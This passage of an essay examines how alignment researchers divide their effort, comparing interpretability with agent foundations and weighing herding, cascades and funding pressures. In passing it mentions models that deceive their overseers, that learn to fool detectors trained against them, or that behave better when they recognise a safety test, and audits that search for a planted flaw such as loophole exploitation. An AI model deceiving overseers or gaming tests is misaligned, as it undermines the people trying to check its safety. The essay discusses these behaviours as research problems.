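In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That suggests 122 is too low as well.

The largest group missing from the count of 620 may be researchers at AI companies. Arb Research's 2025 review counts more than 500 FTEs working "in some sense" on training-based alignment alone. If none of them were among the 620, including them would lower interpretability's share from 20% to 11%. Whether to include them depends on what alignment means. Some researchers count only work aimed directly at making superintelligent systems safe and conclude that almost nobody does it, while others count efforts to supervise, understand and correct today's models and find a few hundred people.

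Agent foundations is small on any definition. The 8 FTEs are in three groups of five, two and one. The list also includes 10 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known organisation in this area, but their work is listed as closed in 2024. The institute has since said that it still has a very small alignment team. Another four people, who work on theory at the Alignment Research Center, are in a separate category. A generous count might reach 15 or 20 people.

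### Counting papers

Arb Research also listed papers and posts by agenda for the year to November 2025. Of roughly 770 entries, about 200 (26%) were on interpretability. These included 44 on sparse coding, which tries to split a model's internal activity into separate recognisable concepts, and 33 on reverse engineering models. Agent foundations had 10 entries. Research on how a system could modify itself without losing its goals, the closest match to the mathematician's idea, was listed separately and had 4.

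These figures overrepresent agendas that readily produce papers. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the review mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about, and the same work can appear under several agendas. A theorist who spends two years on a definition may add nothing to the count. Language models also helped to sort the links, and a member of one group in the review complained that the titles given for the group's three outputs appeared to be invented.

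Publications are a poor guide to staffing too. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates 30 to 60 FTEs for an agenda with only three listed outputs. The estimate is loose, since the people named include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who probably don't work on the agenda full-time.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They mainly studied the near absence of racial harm as a topic in AI safety research, but they also sorted 2,182 safety papers by topic. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

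The percentages exaggerate the decline, because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. Moving three of them into or out of a category would change its share by nine percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable. The figures look quite different as paper counts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | about 417 |
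| Agent foundations | 6 | about 8 |

Interpretability grew about twentyfold, though its share of safety papers fell, and agent foundations stayed about the same size as the field grew. Work that attacks or constrains models, such as red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) and alignment training, grew fastest. Together with related defences, it rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. The concern that newcomers are rushing into one kind of work is therefore worth examining here as well as in interpretability.

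The corpus leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much alignment research appears. It contains only two papers on control from six years of conferences, while Arb Research's review has 22 outputs on control from a single year. Silva and Oduro also classify work on the reliability of narrow AI systems separately from safety, and a broader definition of safety would change every share. A second language model put 85% of the papers it checked in the same topic group as the first, so individual papers may be misclassified, but the overall trend probably holds.

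### The case that too many newcomers choose it

The best-known argument that interpretability attracts too many people is about beginners. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of that year's ARENA course, an advanced training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and he thought many rejected applicants then lost motivation.

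These figures show what beginners wanted to do in 2023, not how many became interpretability researchers. He was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented in the field. ARENA, MATS and a third programme have since broadened their courses, a change he welcomed, so the figures may no longer describe new entrants.

Charbel-Raphaël also argued that interpretability was unlikely to catch models that deceive their overseers, which was the use people most wanted it for. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger devised a scale with eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer any defence against deception. Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached level two. He expected that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

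He had a more basic objection to listing every concept inside a model and checking for dangerous ones. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Danger usually comes from how abilities combine and what the model does with them, so inspecting the parts one by one may miss it.

He therefore wanted newcomers to spread out into technical work for AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and training against adversarial inputs. He made an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. By her own estimate, the mathematician would be a competent interpretability researcher but not an unusually gifted one.

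Ngo objected to how Charbel-Raphaël judged interpretability. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before it was understood, and that demanding such a list would have ruled out much of the best science. Ngo thought interpretability was the clearest route to a principled understanding of how neural networks work, but he agreed that, given the figures for junior researchers, people were probably giving it too much weight. Charbel-Raphaël answered that people could use the electricity argument to defend any research, and that the only way to compare agendas was to examine their particular difficulties.

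The two sides of this exchange are closer than they first appear. Someone can think interpretability is the best single bet and still think 14 projects out of 16 is too many, because even good agendas have diminishing returns. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, calls the critique largely well argued but rejects its conclusion.

Another reply was that some of the objections apply to almost all alignment research. If interpretability is suspect because its results could help build more powerful systems, or because a model trained against a detector may learn to fool it, then any other method of building aligned models is suspect too. Those objections support slowing AI development or working on governance, but they give a technical researcher little reason to prefer one technical agenda to another.

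About a year after the post, its author reviewed his claims. He thought he had probably been wrong to call interpretability harmful overall, and progress on separating a model's internal concepts had surprised him. But he still couldn't name a technique from detailed reverse engineering that beat simpler methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he still wanted a more varied field.

### The case for more people

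In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called for many more researchers to work on interpretability, arguing that the field was in a race with the growing power of AI models. He expected something like a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

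Part of the case for interpretability is that examining a model's internals provides evidence independent of its behaviour. Developers train a model to behave well, so its good behaviour in tests may show only that it has learned to look good. The internal evidence stays independent provided that nobody trains the model to pass the inspection. Amodei compares this to the test data that machine learning researchers keep separate from their training data. He says that asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking people whether they are terrorists.

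He also claimed that recent work on circuits, the chains of internal steps that lead from a question to an answer, had opened many directions that researchers could pursue in parallel. Much of this work, he said, needed little computing power, so academics and independent researchers could do it. If he is right, the benefit of adding researchers may diminish slowly, because newcomers can take unexplored directions instead of joining ones that others are already pursuing.

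The amount of unfinished work in interpretability doesn't necessarily mean that the field needs more people, because better automation may help more. Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in one of its medium-sized models, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion. But an AI system labelled the concepts, and Anthropic was also trying to automate the search for circuits.

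Amodei has a stake in the answer, which he partly discloses. Anthropic was hiring interpretability researchers, investing in interpretability start-ups and hoping to gain a commercial advantage from the results. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but his enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the same view from someone with nothing to gain.

More importantly, Amodei and Charbel-Raphaël were making different comparisons. Amodei complained that interpretability got less attention than the constant release of new models, and invited neuroscientists and other academics to switch. Charbel-Raphaël worried about people who had already decided to work on AI safety. A MATS trainee who chooses interpretability over control is one fewer person working on control, while a neuroscientist who moves into interpretability takes nobody away from other alignment agendas. Both could be right if the field should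 attract more outsiders to interpretability and send more of its own trainees elsewhere.

Some sceptics would rather improve models before trying to understand them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* grants that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but suggests that someone with this view should hope that others disagree. This supports keeping some people in interpretability, but doesn't help decide whether there should be 100 or 300.

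### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Some of the pressure to change came from interpretability researchers themselves. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach. The team chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and suits its skills, then measures progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem with a checkable result. It tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model directly or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time, after which they test what they have learned on a proxy task.

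Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrated the change with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the test misleading. Researchers can make the model act less as if it were being tested by steering it, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs. In the Anthropic work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

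The announcement undercuts Amodei's forecast of a reliable brain scan. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda did not conclude that people should leave the field. His team asked more interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, to adopt the pragmatic approach, and said much of the resulting work would fall outside the usual definition of interpretability. If researchers adopt this approach, headcounts will become less informative, because someone counted under interpretability might spend the year on what others would call evaluations or control.

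Critics think this gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have said in advance how the most important breakthroughs would be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an EA Forum post, criticizes the incentives the pragmatic approach creates. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but the approach compares the results with those of easier, black-box methods. Work that improves understanding without beating those methods then tends to disappear, even if it would have become useful later.

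Both objections are stronger if there is plenty of time before dangerous systems arrive. They also apply to the mathematician's own idea, which would do even worse than ambitious interpretability if she had to show results on today's models.

### What has it contributed to audits?

An audit is a search for hidden problems in a model, ideally before its release. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is better evidence that interpretability is useful than a diagram of a small network, because the teams had to find a problem someone else had hidden. But the flaw was artificial, and because the teams could also use other methods, we can't tell how many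 would have succeeded without interpretability.

Auditors can use the steering work on evaluation awareness to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, which is hard to learn from behaviour alone. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also praised probes, which are simple detectors trained to pick up a particular signal inside a model. He called them boring but effective, and wanted them to be one of several methods for checking whether a system is safe.

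These results partly answer the 2023 critique, since interpretability now helps with practical safety work. They also support part of it, because steering and probes don't require reverse-engineering a whole model. The results are consistent with the expert survey, which rated applied interpretability well above detailed circuit analysis.

For someone choosing a project, how interpretability work is divided among methods may therefore matter more than how much of it there is. In Arb Research's review, sparse coding had 44 outputs, while lie detectors and the monitoring of a model's internal concepts had 11 each. If an extra person now adds most in applied work, interpretability could have too many people on some methods and too few on others. It would help the mathematician to ask what her prospective team would have her do, since building a detector and testing it against a deceptive model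 would be a very different job from cataloguing more concepts.

### Does a large share mean too many people?

None of these counts can show that interpretability has too many researchers, because whether a fifth of the field is too much depends on what share the agenda deserves. To judge that, we need to compare how much one more person would add there with how much they would add elsewhere. If returns are logarithmic, we can do this by dividing each agenda's weight by its headcount.

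The 2025 list has about 15 interpretability researchers for each person in agent foundations. The table compares the value of adding one more researcher to each agenda, under different views of how important the agendas are. A figure above 1 means that the next researcher would add more in agent foundations, assuming equal productivity in both. The last column uses square-root returns, which may suit a young field better.

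| Weight of interpretability relative to agent foundations | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 30 times | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At a weight of 10, the same headcounts lead to opposite conclusions under the two curves. The result also depends on how each agenda is defined. If agent foundations is counted as having 16 people instead of 8, the figures for logarithmic returns halve, and interpretability comes out ahead at a weight of 10 on both curves.

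Personal fit can still decide the choice for one person. If returns are logarithmic and the mathematician would be four times as productive in theory, she should choose theory unless she gives interpretability more than about 60 times the weight of agent foundations. Under square-root returns, the threshold is about 16. Many people who think theory is hopeless would put the ratio above both thresholds, and learning how many researchers work in each area won't change their minds.

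Better evidence would come from asking research leads what their last few recruits produced that the team would otherwise have missed, and which projects they have dropped for lack of people. Competition for places at MATS mainly shows a shortage of places. An agenda can have too many applicants and too few researchers at the same time if experienced people have no time to supervise newcomers. In that case, another mentor could help much more than another applicant.

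## What draws researchers into the same topics?

Of the 16 projects on the 2023 ARENA course, 14 were about interpretability. The trainees may each have weighed the alternatives and reached the same sensible conclusion. They may also have copied one another, made a safe choice, or picked from the projects that the available mentors could supervise. The count alone doesn't show which happened. The mathematician needs to know, because an agenda's popularity is strong evidence that it is good if people judged it independently, but very weak evidence if they imitated one another.

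### Copying people whose reasons are hidden

Herding means choosing an agenda because others have chosen it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can follow each other into a mistake, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. A cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on her own evidence.

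Suppose agenda A is better than agenda B, though nobody knows it, and newcomers choose between them one at a time. Each newcomer studies both agendas privately and correctly judges which is better 70% of the time. Each also sees what earlier newcomers chose, but not their reasons.

The first newcomer has only her own verdict, so she follows it. The second can work out what the first concluded. If his verdict agrees with hers, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out and he tosses a coin. Their choices can turn out in three ways:

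- Both choose A, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595.
- Both choose B, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.
- They choose different agendas, with probability 0.21.

Now suppose the first two newcomers both chose B, but the third judges A to be better. Two people are about three times as likely to agree on an agenda when it is the better one (0.595 against 0.195), which outweighs the 7 to 3 odds for A from her own verdict. Together, the evidence gives B a 57% chance of being better, so she should join it. She would also have joined B if she had judged it better, so the fourth newcomer learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

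If the first two newcomers split, their verdicts cancel and the third starts afresh. The chance that the field eventually settles on B is therefore:

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.247

About a quarter of cascades lead newcomers to the worse agenda. Cascades also start quickly, with only a 0.04% chance that none has begun after ten newcomers.

The next table shows how this depends on the accuracy of private verdicts. The last column gives the error rate if 11 newcomers told each other their verdicts and went with the majority.

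| Accuracy of each verdict | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

A field of several hundred people can therefore be only slightly wiser than one of its members. Better private judgement reduces the risk in this model, but Pastine and Pastine showed that this doesn't always hold under different assumptions. Sharing reasons helps much more. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since 1992, reports that people who can see each other's evidence as well as their choices almost always end up on the right option, because their shared evidence keeps growing.

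In a cascade, a newcomer who sees 300 people in one agenda should be only 75% confident that it is the best, the same as if she had seen two. An empty agenda can mislead her as much as a crowded one. The 2021 survey mentions patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A theoretical idea could get a bad reputation in the same way if two respected people dropped it early and nobody asked why.

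Something like this may have happened to agent foundations. In the discussion of John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a commenter who had received support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that when the institute in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter thought the institute had made important progress but was poorly organised and too little interested in earlier research. If so, its failure would be weaker evidence against the agenda than many people took it to be.

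Cascades are also easy to break. At the start of one, a newcomer who had studied the agendas enough to be right more than 75% of the time would follow her own verdict. If others knew how well informed she was, they would start thinking for themselves again. Real people are also less consistent than the people in the model. In a laboratory version of this game, played in sequences of 40 volunteers, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences.

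The model also assumes that everyone would be equally productive in both agendas and that crowding doesn't matter. The third newcomer thought B had a 57% chance of being better and A a 43% chance, a ratio of 1.31. She should choose A if she would be a third more productive in it, or if it offered a third more to each newcomer because it had fewer people. Cascades are therefore most likely among beginners who don't know what they are good at.

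Alignment researchers publish many arguments, which should make cascades rarer than in the model. But a student who sees which projects her classmates pick may not have read the arguments, and her classmates may not have read them either.

### Being wrong in company

A researcher may also join the crowd against her own judgement to protect her reputation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who care what employers think of their ability. Able managers tend to agree because they see the same real evidence, whereas less able ones react to noise. Employers therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability, so a manager who makes a bad investment looks better if a colleague made it too.

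As a rough example, suppose a funder thinks that each of two researchers has an even chance of being talented, and assumes that both follow their own judgement. Talented researchers all reach the same verdict on an agenda, and that verdict is right 80% of the time. The others guess. The table shows the probability the funder should give to the second researcher being talented once it is clear who chose well.

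| The second researcher's choice | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first researcher's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first researcher's | 53% | 13% |

A researcher's reputation suffers little when she and a colleague make the same mistake, because talented people sometimes misread the same misleading evidence. Being wrong alone harms it much more, because two talented researchers would have agreed. Even when she is right, her reputation gains less if her colleague disagreed than if they were both right.

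If her own judgement differs from the first researcher's, she has an even chance of being right, so following it leaves her with an average rating of 33%. Copying the first researcher gives her 56%. If the funder realises that she would copy regardless of her own judgement, the funder learns nothing from her choice and her rating stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. When she copies, the funder also loses her evidence about which agenda is good.

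Researchers may also choose a popular topic to protect their reputations. If a mathematician spends five years on self-modifying systems and fails, it could look like poor judgement, whereas if she works on interpretability and it disappoints, she will have made the same mistake as hundreds of respected researchers. She might therefore join her colleagues even if she knows exactly why she disagrees with them. This is why publishing reasons does less to reduce this kind of herding than to reduce a cascade, in which researchers assume a topic is promising because others chose it.

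Alignment may be especially prone to this because results take so long. Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* applied economist Robin Hanson's distinction between an "outcome game", where people want to have backed the decision that turns out to be correct, and a "consensus game", where they want to back whatever is popular now. People play the consensus game when consequences are distant, and the commenter argued that nobody yet has concrete feedback on how to align systems more capable than humans. Someone replied that careful thought about the nature of minds already gives plenty of feedback, but researchers ignore it.

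Reputation can also lead researchers to choose different topics, since scientists earn credit for being first. There are no data on whether this effect is stronger among alignment researchers than the pull toward the same topics. A newcomer who needs another grant in six months probably has more reason to choose a safe topic than a professor with a permanent post.

### Selection for quick results

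Researchers in a field can converge on one kind of work even if nobody copies anyone. Wentworth argues that this happens because people who choose tractable problems stay in the field and people who choose hard ones leave. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. After the same few months he has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress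 on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but the importance of Bob's results is much harder to measure than the results themselves.

Differences in how many researchers can continue compound over time. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between an agenda with quick results and one with slow results. Every six months, 80% of those on the quick agenda and 50% of those on the slow one get enough funding and encouragement to continue. After two years, about 20 people remain on the quick agenda and three on the slow one. The quick agenda now has 87% of the remaining researchers, although the newcomers had no initial preference for it and didn't copy each other. These percentages would be the same whichever agenda was more valuable, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

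Wentworth adds a psychological explanation for why some people avoid hard problems from the beginning. Carol, his third character, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by reasoning that progress on the easier problem will help a little, or that future AI systems will handle the hard part. This explanation is more speculative than the story of Alice and Bob, because it requires Wentworth to know what other people are thinking. One commenter doubted that people do this, because in their experience people get social rewards for pointing out new difficulties.

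Some alignment researchers recognise the pressure, though. One commenter on the essay described a "paper grind" in which junior researchers keep producing papers for longer than they should. The commenter said short grants had delayed their own decision to stop. Another wanted trainees to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline.

The strongest replies to Wentworth defend quick results. One commenter argued that, besides the risk that theory never connects with a real system, theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so many of them must be wrong, and those who are wrong and persist will keep working on the wrong problem. The commenter guessed that stubbornness had done as much damage in alignment as looking under the streetlight. Another, taking nearly the opposite view to Wentworth's, said that the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to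 experiment with real machine learning systems. A third quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had pointed out in 2017 that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

Quick feedback can be very valuable. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing something useful. In three years, a researcher can finish either twelve three-month projects, with 1.2 expected successes, or one three-year project, with 0.1. A success on the slow agenda would have to be twelve times as valuable to make up the difference. But this comparison favors quick projects only if the results counted as successes are actually useful. If a three-month project can show only that a method works on a toy problem, twelve of them may teach the researcher little more than that toy problems are solvable.

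Interpretability fits the streetlight story imperfectly. It offers well-defined projects and fast feedback, which would explain its appeal to beginners. But in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone defending Wentworth's argument made an exception for it. They thought most interpretability work was poor, but that the field's selection pressures weren't too bad and that it could plausibly handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times more time than seemed likely.

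Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD can often see a way into the hard problems. The mathematician might therefore make progress where Alice could not, or she might get no further than Alice did. Critics asked whether physicists had achieved much when they tried, and one commenter thought that a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more than technical brilliance. That willingness is hard for a funder to recognise, because someone who is patiently confused has as little to show as someone who is merely stuck.

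Alice's departure can also mislead later newcomers. If she doesn't report her failure, they see only Bob's results. Several commenters therefore wanted researchers to publish their failed attempts, which would also supply some of the reasons missing in a cascade.

### Mentors, jobs and company interest

Newcomers can only choose from the training places available. Suppose one in five researchers takes on a student each year. Interpretability, with 122 FTEs on the 2025 list, would have places for 24 students, while agent foundations, with 8, would have one or two. If every place is filled, new researchers will be split among agendas in almost the same proportions as existing ones. An agenda that was popular ten years ago can therefore stay popular even if everyone now thinks another one is better.

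Courses can strengthen the effect. A commenter on Wentworth's essay said that BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety, had dropped the agent foundations module from its introductory course. The commenter added that three of the five articles in a shorter course on why alignment is difficult were about training models with feedback. Wentworth blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thought attracted fairly typical science students. Someone familiar with MATS disputed this, saying that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its trainees in the previous four or so programmes, and that personal recommendations and posts on X brought in more applicants than student groups.

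Job prospects could also draw people into interpretability who care about safety but want some job security. Interpretability teaches people to run experiments on neural networks, and they can use those skills in well-paid machine learning jobs if they leave alignment. Proving theorems about self-modifying agents is less useful to most employers. But people may instead choose interpretability because they already like machine learning, in which case job prospects would explain little.

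AI companies influence which topics researchers choose by deciding whom to hire and which ideas to adopt. Wentworth describes an imaginary chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other has a theory that, interpreted loosely, allows racing. The executive adopts the second theory, and a version of it becomes the company's official approach, without anyone having to argue in bad faith.

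*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* goes further and suggests that companies favour interpretability because it helps them build better models. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the United States federal budget. The post attributes this spending partly to the similarity between landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon and landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could believe they were serving exploration while the government paid for military technology. Interpretability researchers may likewise believe they are doing pure safety work while companies use their results to find inefficiencies in models and speed up development. The post's example is Hyena, a model design whose inventors drew partly on interpretability tests.

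The historical evidence is too weak to support the analogy. Less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and crewed spacecraft have little use in a nuclear war. NASA also tended to modify existing military rockets, so the technology often passed from the military to NASA. The space race was also meant to persuade neutral countries that the American system was superior.

Critics also doubted the claim about AI companies. One argued that no major advance in making models more powerful had yet depended on interpretability. Others thought this too confident, because interpretability could have influenced many researchers' thinking about neural networks in ways no one can trace. But such a vague benefit doesn't explain well why companies fund interpretability, since every competitor shares it. Training models with human feedback has a far more obvious commercial use.

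Company leaders may like interpretability because it resembles the machine learning they already understand and know how to judge. A later author comment on the rocket post still mostly stands by the claim that interpretability could speed up AI development, but acknowledges other explanations for its dominance, including that the skills are transferable and that companies can easily assess the work. These explanations are more plausible than a hidden commercial motive, and they don't require anyone to be mistaken about what the research is for.

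### What happened in other sciences?

Other sciences have much longer publication records than alignment, long enough to measure how researchers choose topics. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analysed more than six million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry from 1934 to 2008. They built networks linking chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. A paper could introduce a new chemical, make a new link between known ones, or return to an existing link.

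More than 60% of the papers made no new links, and the mix of strategies hardly changed over time. Innovative papers were more likely to be highly cited, but Foster and colleagues concluded that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of producing nothing publishable. Prizewinners had taken more risks than other scientists.

This finding is good evidence that science is conservative but rather weak evidence of herding, because a scientist who never looked at her colleagues' choices could still prefer a safe project if she needed a publication. It fits Wentworth's selection explanation better than it fits a cascade. It also doesn't show that 60% is too high, since much useful science consists of checking and extending what is already known. Failed projects rarely appear among published abstracts, so the risk of failure is harder to measure than the reward for success.

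Neglect is clearer in genetics, where research concentrates on about 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. To explain why, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model on each gene's chemical, physical and biological properties, such as its length and how active it is in cells (*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 2018). These properties, together with what was known about related genes in laboratory animals, predicted much of the variation in how many papers had been published on a gene and when the first one appeared.

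Many of the properties made a gene easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, so concentrating on those genes was reasonable at the time. Stoeger and colleagues found that the pattern persisted after better methods arrived, even though other evidence linked some of the ignored genes to disease. Young scientists who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead their own laboratories.

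A shared and correct judgement about which genes matter can't easily explain this, but herding is only one of the remaining explanations. Laboratories already had materials and expertise for the familiar genes, and the career figures suggest that selection removed some of the people who tried others. Those people may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways, such as working in weaker laboratories. Interpretability research faces a similar risk. If beginners keep studying the parts of models for which good software already exists, what the field knows will depend on which software was available.

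Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin had better evidence of cause and effect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they compared life-science fields that had lost one of 452 eminent scientists to an early death with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. The deaths had nothing to do with how promising the fields were, so any later difference was probably due to the loss of the leader.

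The dead scientists' collaborators published fewer papers, while people who had never worked with the dead scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had kept them out by directly controlling journals or grants.

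These fields probably lost good ideas while their leaders were alive, so it is unlikely that everyone had judged the field correctly. But the outsiders had been avoiding popular topics, not crowding into them, and some may have entered afterwards because a strong competitor had gone, which is a sensible response to diminishing returns. An 8% increase also leaves most of the pattern of research unchanged. In alignment, the closest parallel would be a newcomer who avoids proposing a different approach to interpretability because its best-known researchers seem to have settled the matter. Prominent researchers can also reopen a question themselves, as Google DeepMind's change of direction in 2025 shows.

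AI tools may be further narrowing the range of topics researchers study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

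Much of the individual gain may reflect who adopts AI, since productive scientists with good equipment could be the first to use it. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing occurs because AI works best where data are already plentiful. If so, this would be a new streetlight effect, and scientists could converge on the same topics without imitating anyone. Their data cover decades of machine learning, so they provide little evidence about recent AI agents. But a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* expected the same problem in alignment, because language models would by default be much better at safety work on existing systems than at the foundational problems.

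### Telling imitation from good judgement

These studies show that scientists avoid risk, stay with familiar material and sometimes defer to leaders. Such habits can concentrate research without anyone ignoring their own evidence, so none of the studies isolates herding. The best evidence for cascades comes from cases outside science and from experiments in which researchers give people private evidence and observe their choices.

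Training programmes could collect much better data on alignment researchers. Before a course begins, they could ask trainees to rank the agendas privately and give their reasons, then compare the rankings with the projects the trainees choose. They could also show a random half of the trainees how many people chose each agenda in earlier years. The table shows results that would favour each explanation.

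| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cascade | Trainees move towards popular agendas when they see the numbers, but move back when they also see other people's reasons |
| Reputation | Trainees choose more unusual projects when future employers won't find out what they chose |
| Selection | Starting choices are varied, and people on slow agendas leave more often unless they receive longer grants |
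| Supply | Many trainees want a different agenda but can't find a mentor or a funded place |
| Sound judgement | Private rankings agree before trainees see each other's choices, and new recruits to the popular agenda contribute at least as much as they would elsewhere |

Private agreement among trainees would be weak evidence by itself, because they may all have read the same arguments, as may the experts who set research priorities. Someone would also have to judge what each agenda's newest recruits had achieved, preferably without knowing how popular the agenda was.

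Several explanations could also apply to the same person. A trainee might first notice interpretability because her friends chose it, pick it because it has more mentors, and stay because she gets results. If a programme offered longer grants but no extra theory mentors, she would probably still choose interpretability.

The mathematician can do a small version of this research by asking ten interpretability researchers which other agendas they seriously considered and what changed their minds. If they give different reasons based on their own attempts, she should give their agreement considerable weight. If eight of them mention the same essay, she should read it and count the eight as roughly one opinion.

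## Can uncoordinated choices produce a good division of effort?

Even if every alignment researcher chooses an agenda for good reasons and without copying anyone else, the field could still divide its effort badly, because a choice that makes sense for one person can be wasteful when everybody makes it. Philosophers and economists study this problem with mathematical models of scientific communities.

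### Ten researchers and two agendas

Ten equally able researchers can each work on agenda A or agenda B. Exactly one of the two can succeed, and everyone agrees that it is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. On the right agenda, each researcher has a 20% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, so n people solve it with probability 1 − 0.8^n. On the wrong agenda nobody succeeds. If n people work on A, the chance that somebody in the group succeeds is:

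0.7 × (1 − 0.8^n) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^(10 − n))

| On A | On B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.691 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.672 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.268 |

The best split is seven people on A and three on B, even though the three on B will probably have wasted their time. The tenth person on A would add only 1.9 percentage points to the group's chance of success, because nine others are already trying, while the first person on B would add 6.

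The simplest rule is to join whichever agenda is more likely to succeed. Everyone agrees that this is A, so all ten join it and the group's chance of success is 0.625. The same thing happens when every newcomer follows the same ranking.

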